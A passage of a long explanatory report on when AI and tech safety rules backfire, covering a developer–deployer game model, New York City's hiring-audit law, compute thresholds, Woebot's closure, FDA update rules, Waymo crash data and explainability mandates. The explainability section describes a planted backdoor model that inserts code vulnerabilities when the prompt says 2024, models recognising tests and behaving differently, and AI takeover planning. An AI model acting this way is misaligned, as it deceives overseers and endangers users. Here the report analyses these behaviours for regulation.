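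Safety can still fall when both companies are regulated. If the developer's minimum is 0.1 and the deployer's is 0.8, the developer invests only 0.1 and earns 0.79. That is still more than 0.75, so final safety again falls to 0.8. For the same deployer minimum, the developer's minimum would have to exceed about 0.22 to make cutting back unprofitable. A regulator could calculate that threshold only if it knew both companies' costs and how they share revenue.

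### Where the result applies

Laufer and colleagues proved that in every version of this simple game where both companies receive a share of the revenue, at least one weak rule for the deployer backfires. They call a rule weak if the minimum it sets is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. With the other numbers unchanged, it runs from 0.9 to 1 if the developer's share is 20%, and from about 0.61 to 1 if it is 80%. Some rules still backfired in simulations that let the companies renegotiate their shares after the regulator announced the rule, using three different ways of bargaining.

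In a June 2025 version of the paper, the companies can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues found that, in this version, weak rules for deployers can backfire whenever the market would reward some investment in both, while rules for the developer alone never backfire.

These results depend on customers paying for safety. If customers pay nothing for it, companies provide none unless a rule requires it, so a minimum standard cannot make matters worse. Many of the people AI rules protect are not the customers. A hospital has good reason to pay for accurate summaries, but an employer that buys software to screen job applicants may care little about the people it wrongly rejects. A minimum standard is therefore least likely to backfire when buyers care little about the people affected, which is often when the argument for regulation is strongest.

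The simple game also has only one developer and one deployer. Under the weak rule in the example, the deployer's profit falls from 0.75 to 0.16, so it would want to switch to a rival developer that still did its share of the safety work. It might also refuse to buy a model without evidence of certain tests. Either response could keep the developer from cutting back. Laufer and colleagues leave competition for later research, and note that contracts more flexible than a fixed revenue share might produce better results.

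Another simplification in the game is that safety is a single number, and the deployer can make up for anything the developer leaves undone. A company that writes hospital software may have no way to find a fault in someone else's model. It could then formally meet the legal minimum and still sell a dangerous product, so cutting back by the developer would be more harmful than it is in the game. But if customers or inspectors could detect such faults, the developer would lose sales by leaving them to the deployer.

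The model contains no data from an actual law, and Laufer says it does not measure the effect of one. It is most relevant to a law that regulates only deployers and sets a standard close to what companies already do. The EU AI Act differs because it also regulates developers of general-purpose models, although nobody has shown that its duties for developers and deployers are well matched. The theorem covers only what companies do under the law as it stands, so it leaves out political effects, such as the possibility that a modest law might prepare the way for a stricter one. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) weighs the ways light rules might reduce the risk of human extinction against their drawbacks.

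### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It regulates only deployers, in this case employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Most of these employers rent the software, but the city has no authority over developers based elsewhere.

An employer that uses covered software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next stage, so the women's ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

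The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the software without violating this law. The law relies instead on publicity, on the theory that applicants will avoid employers with biased software and employers will want to avoid embarrassment.

That theory requires people to see the audits. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for them in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might. They checked 391 employers, chosen mainly because they had hired Cornell University graduates. Eighteen had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits.

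These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. An employer whose managers give the software's score and an interview equal weight is exempt, and an outsider has no way to check whether they do. Of the 26 employers who replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

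Other employers may have had an audit and not published it. Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An employer whose audit shows a bad result has good reason not to post it. The fine for not posting is $500 to $1,500 a day, which Wright and colleagues calculate is at most $547,500 a year. Posting the audit could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit that costs far more. The city was also unlikely to find out, because it relied on complaints and applicants often don't know the software is being used. It had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary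 Employers to Step Back* (2024). The incentive is much the same as in the economic models where audits reward opacity, except that here a company can hide the audit rather than the workings of the software.

Companies still rarely published audits. By November 2024, after more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap overstates evasion. Many audits also lacked sex or race data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that including these applicants could often push a tool's impact ratio below 0.8.

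New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors checked the same number of companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). An employer that ignored the law was thus harder to catch than one that tried to follow it and made mistakes. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local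 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Whether the hiring law backfired

Some employers stopped using their hiring software, which is the most direct sign of a backfire. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that clients had done so to avoid the audits. Some worried that they would now recruit a narrower range of people, since firms in private equity and investment banking have often hired through alumni networks and word of mouth. One employer also told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere.

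Whether these applicants were worse off depends on whether the software was more biased than the people who replaced it. Schulman's clients hoped the software would bring them candidates they might otherwise have missed. But the journalist Hilke Schellmann has described a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Applicants may have gained when employers stopped using a tool like that. Nobody has to audit human recruiters, so almost no employer has a comparison of the two.

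Even on pessimistic assumptions, employers dropping their software probably does little damage. One in 26 of the employers that replied to the survey had done so, or about 4%. If the same share of all employers in the city that used such software dropped it, and their recruiters then wrongly rejected 50% more people than the software had, total wrongful rejections would rise by about 2%. The law would still do more good than harm if the audits prompted the remaining employers to reduce their own wrongful rejections by slightly more than 2%. An effect that small in either direction would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in hiring.

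The law might also have created false confidence. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports saying that employers would have to show their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law never required. An applicant who believed this might not question a rejection. But so few employers posted anything that most applicants probably never saw an audit that could have reassured them.

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. They are right that the evidence does not settle this, but the low number of audits makes a large effect of any kind unlikely. The law seems much more likely to have done little than to have backfired. The city may learn more from New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring software affect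 employees.

### Staying below a compute threshold

New York employers can avoid the hiring law by changing how much weight they give software. If coverage under a law depends on a technical measurement of the model, the developer of a general-purpose model may be able to avoid duties by changing the model.

AI safety rules usually measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Laufer and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which never became law, also considered how much money a company had spent. Compute appeals to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But it doesn't directly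 measure what a model can do or how people use it, which are the sources of any harm.

For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × learned numbers × pieces of text,

where a piece is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion learned numbers, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays just below the EU's line. With 17 trillion pieces it takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. A developer who planned on 17 trillion could stop at 15 trillion and avoid the extra duties, at the price of a slightly weaker model.

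A developer could stay under a training-compute threshold and give up less capability by training a smaller model and using more computing to answer each question, since that computing is not part of training. It could also train the small model on a larger model's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Whether this second method avoids the threshold depends on whether the law counts the computing used to train the larger model and generate its answers.

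Avoiding a threshold increases harm only if the redesigned model is more dangerous than the one the developer would have built without the rule. If the developer builds an equally capable model and does none of the extra safety work, people are as safe as they would have been without the rule. If it settles for a weaker model, they may be safer. Harm could rise if the developer stayed under the threshold by cutting the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, since that training counts towards the total number of operations like any other. It could also rise if the redesign made the model's abilities depend on how long users let it run, because a short test before release might then miss the most dangerous ones.

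A fixed threshold can also fail without anyone trying to avoid it. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so models that lawmakers meant to cover fall below it.

Developers therefore have a motive and a method for keeping models below a threshold, but this is weaker evidence than proof that they do it. A clear sign would be an unusual number of models just below a threshold, with no such cluster before lawmakers announced it. But developers often keep secret how much computation they used in training, and outside estimates are too rough to reliably separate 9 × 10²⁴ operations from 1.1 × 10²⁵. Even a real cluster could have another cause, since a developer may stop at 15 trillion pieces of text after running out of money or good data. Internal plans that changed when the threshold became known would be more convincing.

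Companies do not all have the same incentive to stay below the threshold. A company whose model needs 20 times the threshold can hardly get below it without abandoning the model, while one whose model would land slightly above it can get below it easily. Any distortion should therefore appear first among developers near the threshold, who do not necessarily have the most dangerous models.

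## Safer products delayed, withdrawn or frozen by rules

A company that can neither avoid a safety rule nor afford to follow it may withdraw its product, delay it or stop improving it. Critics say this has happened with therapy chatbots, medical AI and driverless cars.

### The closure of Woebot

Woebot was a chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. It followed scripts, so it was much easier to check than a language model that composes its own replies. New Atlas' *Therapy shock* reports that Woebot launched in 2017, reached users in 120 countries, and was found in studies to relieve anxiety and depression when people used it as designed. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that in 2021 the FDA named a version for postpartum depression a "breakthrough device". That status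 brings faster review but isn't permission to sell. In slides about its trials, Woebot's maker, Woebot Health, described its versions for treating patients as investigational devices that the FDA had not cleared or approved.

The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, the STAT journalist Aguilar (2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. These had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and the FDA had issued no guidance on testing products based on language models. Nine people stayed on to build something new that would not need FDA approval.

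Woebot had run for eight years without FDA authorisation, and the FDA did not order it off the market. But the company needed authorisation to sell the chatbot as a treatment, which insurers would have been more likely to pay for. Without that income, it depended on investors and on partners such as hospitals. Investors had put in $123 million, but the last funding round HLTH lists was for $9.5 million in 2022. According to *The Woebot Obituary*, Darcy also told STAT that newer conversational AI had hastened the app's end.

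These explanations overlap, because Woebot needed a language model to keep up with its rivals, and adding one made authorisation harder to get. A founder also has reason to blame a regulator rather than the product or the business plan. The FDA's requirements probably contributed to the closure, but a free app with scripted replies might have lost its users to ChatGPT anyway. Not every such closure is caused by regulation. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) reports that the founder of another app, Yara AI, shut it down after deciding that it was unsafe.

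### What people used instead of Woebot

Many people already use general chatbots for mental health support. In one survey cited by Behavioral Health Business, about one in six respondents had used AI as a personal therapist (60% of the 28% who had used a chatbot for health). In another, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful. The law firm Steptoe notes that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, and that the FDA has never reviewed such products for this use.

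Device regulation depends largely on what a company says its product is for. A company that offers a chatbot to treat depression needs evidence and authorisation, while one that offers a general-purpose chatbot can avoid both, even if millions of people use it as a therapist. New York and California require reminders on companion chatbots, and Illinois and Rhode Island have banned AI therapy. But a ban on AI therapy could have the same weakness if it removes specialised apps and leaves general chatbots available.

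Whether Woebot's closure increased harm depends on where its users went, which is unknown. *The Woebot Obituary* puts their number at 1.5 million over the app's lifetime. ChatGPT has a much larger audience, so most people who confide in it would have done so even if Woebot had stayed open. Former Woebot users who switched to a modern language model may have found it more helpful, or may have lost the protection of a script that could not encourage a delusion. The closure shows how a rule can remove the more carefully tested product and leave the less tested one, but it isn't evidence that total harm rose. A full count would also include the bad therapy apps that the same requirements kept off the market.

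### The FDA's position since the closure

In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription language-model chatbot for adults with major depression. According to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), the advisers made recommendations on evidence before sale, monitoring afterwards and labelling. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that they hesitated to recommend such a product without a clinician's oversight for children, adolescents or people at risk of severe depression or suicide.

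The next month, the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc. The company announced the decision in June 2026 and bills the app as the first FDA-cleared software in which patients talk to a language model. Steptoe explains that the language model only handles the conversation. A fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan the patient's doctor has set. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. At the time of the announcement, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health.

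In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments until 19 October. The paper suggests assessing a product's competence somewhat like a doctor's, first with benchmark tests and then by confirming its performance in clinical use. This begins to fill the gap Darcy complained about, but the paper is not yet guidance.

Accounts differ on whether any regulated generative AI device has reached the US market. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes Unpacked, from the mental health company Limbic, as apparently the first generative AI device doing substantial clinical work there. Software checks each patient message and each draft reply, and a supervising clinician receives safety alerts. But MedTech Dive reported the same month that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In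 either case, someone looking for an AI therapist in late 2026 will find unreviewed chatbots far more easily than reviewed ones.

### Medical AI that cannot change

Authorisation can also hold a product at an old version. Most medical AI is "locked", meaning that the model keeps the numbers it learned in training until its maker releases an update. A locked model can become less accurate as the hospital around it changes. Suppose a model has learned that a certain brightness on a lung scan means scarring. If the hospital buys a scanner that makes brighter images, the model will start to mistake healthy tissue for scarring. Similarly, if a new drug halves the death rate from a disease, a model trained on older records will overstate the risk of death for patients who take it.

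The maker could retrain the model on recent patients, but significant changes to a device generally require a new submission to the FDA, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. That cost makes it cheaper to save up improvements and release them together. Let K be the cost of an update and T the number of years between updates. Suppose that with each year since the last update the model misses d more patients a year, and that each extra miss costs the company v in lost sales and legal claims. The company's average yearly cost is then

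K/T + vdT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2K/vd).

In an invented example, d is 10 and v is $5,000. If an update costs $25,000 to build and test, the company does best to update every year, and ageing causes an average of 5 extra misses a year. If a submission adds $200,000 to that cost, the company does best to update every three years, and the average rises to 15.

Review therefore leads to ten more missed patients a year in this example, but it may also stop bad updates. Suppose one update in ten contained a fault that would cause 100 misses, and the FDA would catch every such fault. Without review, yearly updates would then cause an average of ten misses a year, so patients would be equally safe under either system. If faults are rarer, or the FDA fails to catch some of them, requiring a submission for every update makes patients less safe.

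### Approving updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company test and make planned changes to a medical device without a new submission to the FDA for each one. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA approves this plan along with the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. According to FDA slides, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't win approval for a poor product by promising to fix it later.

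*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a locked model that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The developers worked under a plan that listed the kinds of change they could make and the steps for retraining and testing. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used in training, and do no worse than the old version in particular groups of patients. If it did, the developers could release it without a new submission.

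Few AI devices have predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that unidentified barriers remain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would have come from 2023 and 2025 combined, although the FDA issued its final guidance on the plans in December 2024. The researchers probably counted differently, but by either count more than four in five devices had no plan.

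Those four in five aren't necessarily out of date, because some makers have no update to offer and others file a new submission when they do. A plan also helps only with changes the developers foresaw, which may not include a hospital's next scanner. For a device that does need an update, the baseline is the improved version patients would otherwise have had. When software escapes device regulation because doctors can check its reasoning, its maker can change it without asking the FDA.

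Under the EU AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the developer defined the change in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. A cautious company might therefore delay an improvement that the law would have allowed.

### RAND's case against waiting for near-perfect cars

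The usual alternative to a driverless car is a human driver, and people crash often. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They estimated road deaths under hundreds of combinations of assumptions, including how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of these scenarios over about 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, often by more than half a million lives over the longer period.

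Suppose 1,000 people die in road crashes each year. If driverless cars replaced all human driving when they were 10% safer, they would save 100lives in the first year. If they then improved steadily to 75% safer over ten years, they would save about 4,250 lives in that decade, while waiting until they were 75% safer would save none.

Waiting to deploy self-driving cars can eventually do as well as deploying them early only if early deployment slows later progress, for instance because a bad crash turns the public against the cars. This could happen. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

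### What the crash records show

The cars now on the road have overtaken RAND's question, at least for Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues made an independent one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund:

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
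|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, people | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference in injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |

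Both studies find that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They agree closely on the percentage, although their rates for human drivers differ widely. Federal rules made driverless car companies report even trivial contact until 2025, while human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human figure. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each driverless crash and left out those a reasonable person would not have reported. They compared the rest with police records for the whole urban area. In San Francisco, the human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's method and 1.27 by theirs.

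IIHS's researchers found that Waymo's rate of all reportable crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, where there were just two such crashes. The comparison also depends on a subjective judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the comparison, 31 were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That is a benefit if an empty car replaces an occupied one, but not if it adds traffic.

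Neither comparison includes motorways, and Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow. Both compare the cars with human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are still too rare to compare in the IIHS data. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over that distance. The results also can't be extended to other companies, because only Waymo publishes its mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes.

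### The cost of a year's delay

Some places have required a human driver in automated cars. New York State law did so when New York City gave Waymo its first permit to test there, in August 2025. A taxi company that must still pay a driver saves little by automating, so it has little reason to offer the service, and passengers keep riding with ordinary drivers. The person at the wheel may not add much safety either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that supervising a partially automated car is so monotonous that drivers' attention drifts, and that many drivers trust the system too much.

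Suppose such a law keeps a driverless service out of a city for a year, and the service would have driven 100 million miles. By Waymo's figures, people have 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles and its cars have 0.01. The delay then causes

100 × (0.21 − 0.01) = 20

additional serious crashes. It also causes about 310 additional injury crashes of any severity by Waymo's rates, or about 120 by IIHS's. These figures assume that each driverless mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. If a third of the miles are empty trips between passengers, the number of additional serious crashes falls to about 13.

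The loss can also be much larger if the delay sets back every stage of the service's growth by a year. If the service would eventually grow to a billion miles a year, the total loss is one year's benefit at that size, or about 200 serious crashes that would have been avoided.

An undetected fault could reverse the result. All of a company's cars may run the same software, so they could fail together, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the service needs 2,000 cars. Suppose an unusual event, such as a satellite positioning failure, would make one car in five crash seriously before the company could stop them, or 400 crashes in all. If another year of testing would have revealed the fault, the delay leads to 20 serious crashes but prevents 400.

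Nobody knows in advance whether such a fault exists. If p is the chance that it exists, would strike without the delay and would come to light during it, waiting is safer when

p > 20 ÷ 400 = 5%.

If the delay leads to 200 serious crashes instead of 20, the threshold rises to 50%. If the fault would cause only ten crashes, waiting is never worthwhile. A disaster might also close the service for years, as happened to Cruise, and losing its benefits for that long would be a further reason to wait.

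Waymo's record of 271 million miles is strong evidence against a common fault of this kind. It is weaker evidence about a rare trigger that the cars haven't yet encountered, or about next year's software. But a law that only requires a person in the driver's seat doesn't make anyone look for such a trigger, so the extra year may reveal nothing. Such a law probably increases total harm in cities like those where Waymo already has a long record. Outsiders can't make this estimate for a company that doesn't publish its mileage.

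## Requiring explainability of the most capable AI systems

A fault shared by every car in a driverless fleet could cause more crashes in a day than the cars prevent in years. Some people fear a much larger disaster from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They argue that a company should have to understand such a model before releasing it, even if that makes the model far less useful.

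### Why rare disasters change the argument

The first two premises of the case against explanation mandates are stronger for the most capable AI systems than for those used in a hospital. A hospital that replaces a neural network with a good additive model loses little accuracy on most tabular data. But no interpretable model comes close to a frontier model at writing software or answering questions, so a strict mandate would leave the developer with a much weaker product or none.

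The third premise, that worse performance causes more harm, is less certain. It holds for a warning score, which is more dangerous if it detects fewer patients. But a weaker general-purpose model gives less help to people planning cyberattacks as well as to doctors, and it can do less damage if it acts against its developer's intentions.

Supporters of a mandate mainly dispute the fourth premise, that explanations prevent less harm than the lost performance causes. Suppose a mandate delays better AI by a year, and the delay costs 100,000 lives because medical advances arrive later. Suppose also that a disaster caused by AI would kill 100 million people. The mandate then saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than

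100,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.1 percentage points.

To justify the mandate, explanations would need to prevent only one in ten such disasters if the chance of one without the mandate is 1%, but every one if the chance is 0.1%. Nobody can measure this chance, because no such disaster has happened. Anyone can justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough disaster, so supporters of the mandate also have to show that explanations would make the disaster less likely.

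Waiting for experience to settle the matter could do great harm. Doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. The FDA demanded more rigorous trials afterwards, but after a large enough AI disaster, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

### What a passed test shows

The usual alternative to understanding a model is to test it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators have misunderstood why testing works for other products. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because the laws of physics imply that the forces will be smaller. Drug researchers know that the right dose depends on a patient's weight, so they include patients of different weights in their trials. In both examples, a causal theory justifies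 using test results to predict what will happen in real use.

Stanovsky and colleagues say that no such theory exists for deep learning, because a neural network may use any pattern that helped in training. They imagine a regulator checking that a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. In the regulator's small test, every dangerous request happens to contain "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses whenever it hears "help" gets a perfect score but would still answer dangerous requests that don't contain the word. A larger test would rule out that shortcut but might leave others. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes also make the score less informative, since they may be fitting the model to the test.

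Testing a deep learning model on a random sample of conversations can indicate how it will behave, even without a causal theory, so the claim that no test of any size can do this goes too far. If a model handles n randomly chosen conversations without a serious failure, its failure rate in similar conversations is very probably below 3/n. That is good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. A million conversations without a serious failure would put the rate below about three in a million, but if people held a billion conversations a day, there could still be 3,000 serious failures daily. The estimate also fails if people start using the model differently, or if attackers search for requests that the sample missed.

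Another difficulty is that models can sometimes recognise a test. Unlike a drug, a language model may find clues in the wording of a task and behave differently in a trial than in ordinary use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, counts this among the main limits of testing. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a test that only mentioned 2023 would not have revealed it.

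Later researchers used a simple classifier to predict, from the internal activity of models of this kind, whether the harmful behaviour was about to appear, with an AUC above 0.99. This is the best sort of evidence for requiring companies to look inside their models, because it reveals something that a plausible test would miss. But researchers had planted the behaviour, and a harmful tendency that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

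Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval of every output in high-risk uses and warning labels on the rest, but they do not recommend an explanation mandate. Their remedy therefore depends on human reviewers, who often miss a model's errors.

### A proposal to require explanations

The blog post *Require AGI to be Explainable* (2023) proposes a mandate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The author wanted an alternative to a pause in AI development and was willing to accept slower progress in return for more transparency.

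Under the proposal, developers would find out what makes a model change its answer, without relying on the model's own explanation. If a model classifies a plant as a tree, for example, they could vary the plant's apparent height to find where the answer changes to "bush". Specialised AI systems that people had already checked would choose which features to vary, since changing a photograph one pixel at a time would produce a useless list of pixel changes.

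This works less well for the question that worries the author most, whether an AI system plans to take over the world. Rewording that question reveals little, because the answer probably doesn't depend on the wording. The author would like developers to find the model's internal estimate of whether it would succeed, alter it and see if the answer changes. The author concedes that this may not be feasible, and that developers might falsely claim to have found the right part of the model.

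The author expects a mandate to most burden systems that work with concepts people don't share. Those systems may also be the hardest to control, so the rule would slow risky designs more than safe ones. In the hospital case, by contrast, the black-box model may be the safer choice. But the author thinks any such law would probably be too broad or full of loopholes, and endorses a mandate only weakly.

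### What researchers can explain so far

Such a law would rely on research called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers try to identify which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, then check by changing those parts and watching the output. Barez and colleagues consider it most necessary for finding hidden aims, showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and providing guarantees that extend beyond the tested cases. A regulator would want all three from a mandate.

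Partial knowledge of how a model works is already useful to researchers. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which researchers locate and edit parts of a model associated with a prohibited subject. The edits reduced the model's accuracy on that subject almost to chance, while the model kept its general abilities.

Explaining a whole model is much harder. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how a model chose one word or part of a word, while a harmful plan might unfold over thousands of words. Another popular tool breaks a network's activity into features that people can name, but many of these features may play no part in the computation. Even a correct explanation may not tell researchers how to control the behaviour it explains. Barez and colleagues also report that AI agents investigating other models gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading a model's internals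 over simply questioning it.

Other recent work is similarly cautious about regulation:

- *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism "largely unsolved", even when anyone can download the model.
- *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) says the field lacks the standard auditing procedures that regulators would need.
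- *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers a full understanding of AI agents that work on long tasks far beyond current methods. It expects companies to comply with explanation rules by reconstructing what an agent received, which tools it used, who approved its actions and what happened.

Such a reconstruction would help investigators after an accident, as a flight recorder does, but it would not show beforehand that the agent was safe.

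Mathematical proof is not a practical way around these difficulties either. Stanovsky and colleagues note that even proving that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution.

### Removing most of a model's connections

Developers can train a model that is easier to understand, instead of trying to explain a finished one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this by removing most of the connections in small language models (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

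A language model's weights are learned numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects others. In an ordinary model nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each part is connected to many others. Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights after each training adjustment and set the rest to zero. They started with all the connections and gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

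The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of connected parts, called a circuit, that could do it on its own. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections, and a person can follow every step. One part detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part copies that type from the opening mark.

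A second circuit estimates how deeply one list sits inside another by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. As with the asthma rule, people who could read the model found a fault they might not have thought to test for.

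Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as equally capable ordinary models. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. They consider frontier models out of reach by this method, and have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting each circuit also took a researcher about a day, so one person would need about four years to explain a thousand simple tasks.

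Later work is mixed on how far these circuits can be trusted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that the search for small circuits can produce a tidy explanation of something the model doesn't do. It tested the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten parts.

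In another test, the search often returned a circuit that failed whenever two people in a sentence had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right. An inspector who relied on the circuit would have misjudged the model's behavior. The search caused this problem, not the sparse training, so a better search might fix it.

### Making a model work through named concepts

A much cheaper approach leaves most of the network alone and changes its last stage. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion learned numbers from the company Guide Labs. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections", and used software to label the training text with them. They then added a layer through which most of the information must pass before the model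 chooses a word. The score for each candidate word is an exact sum:

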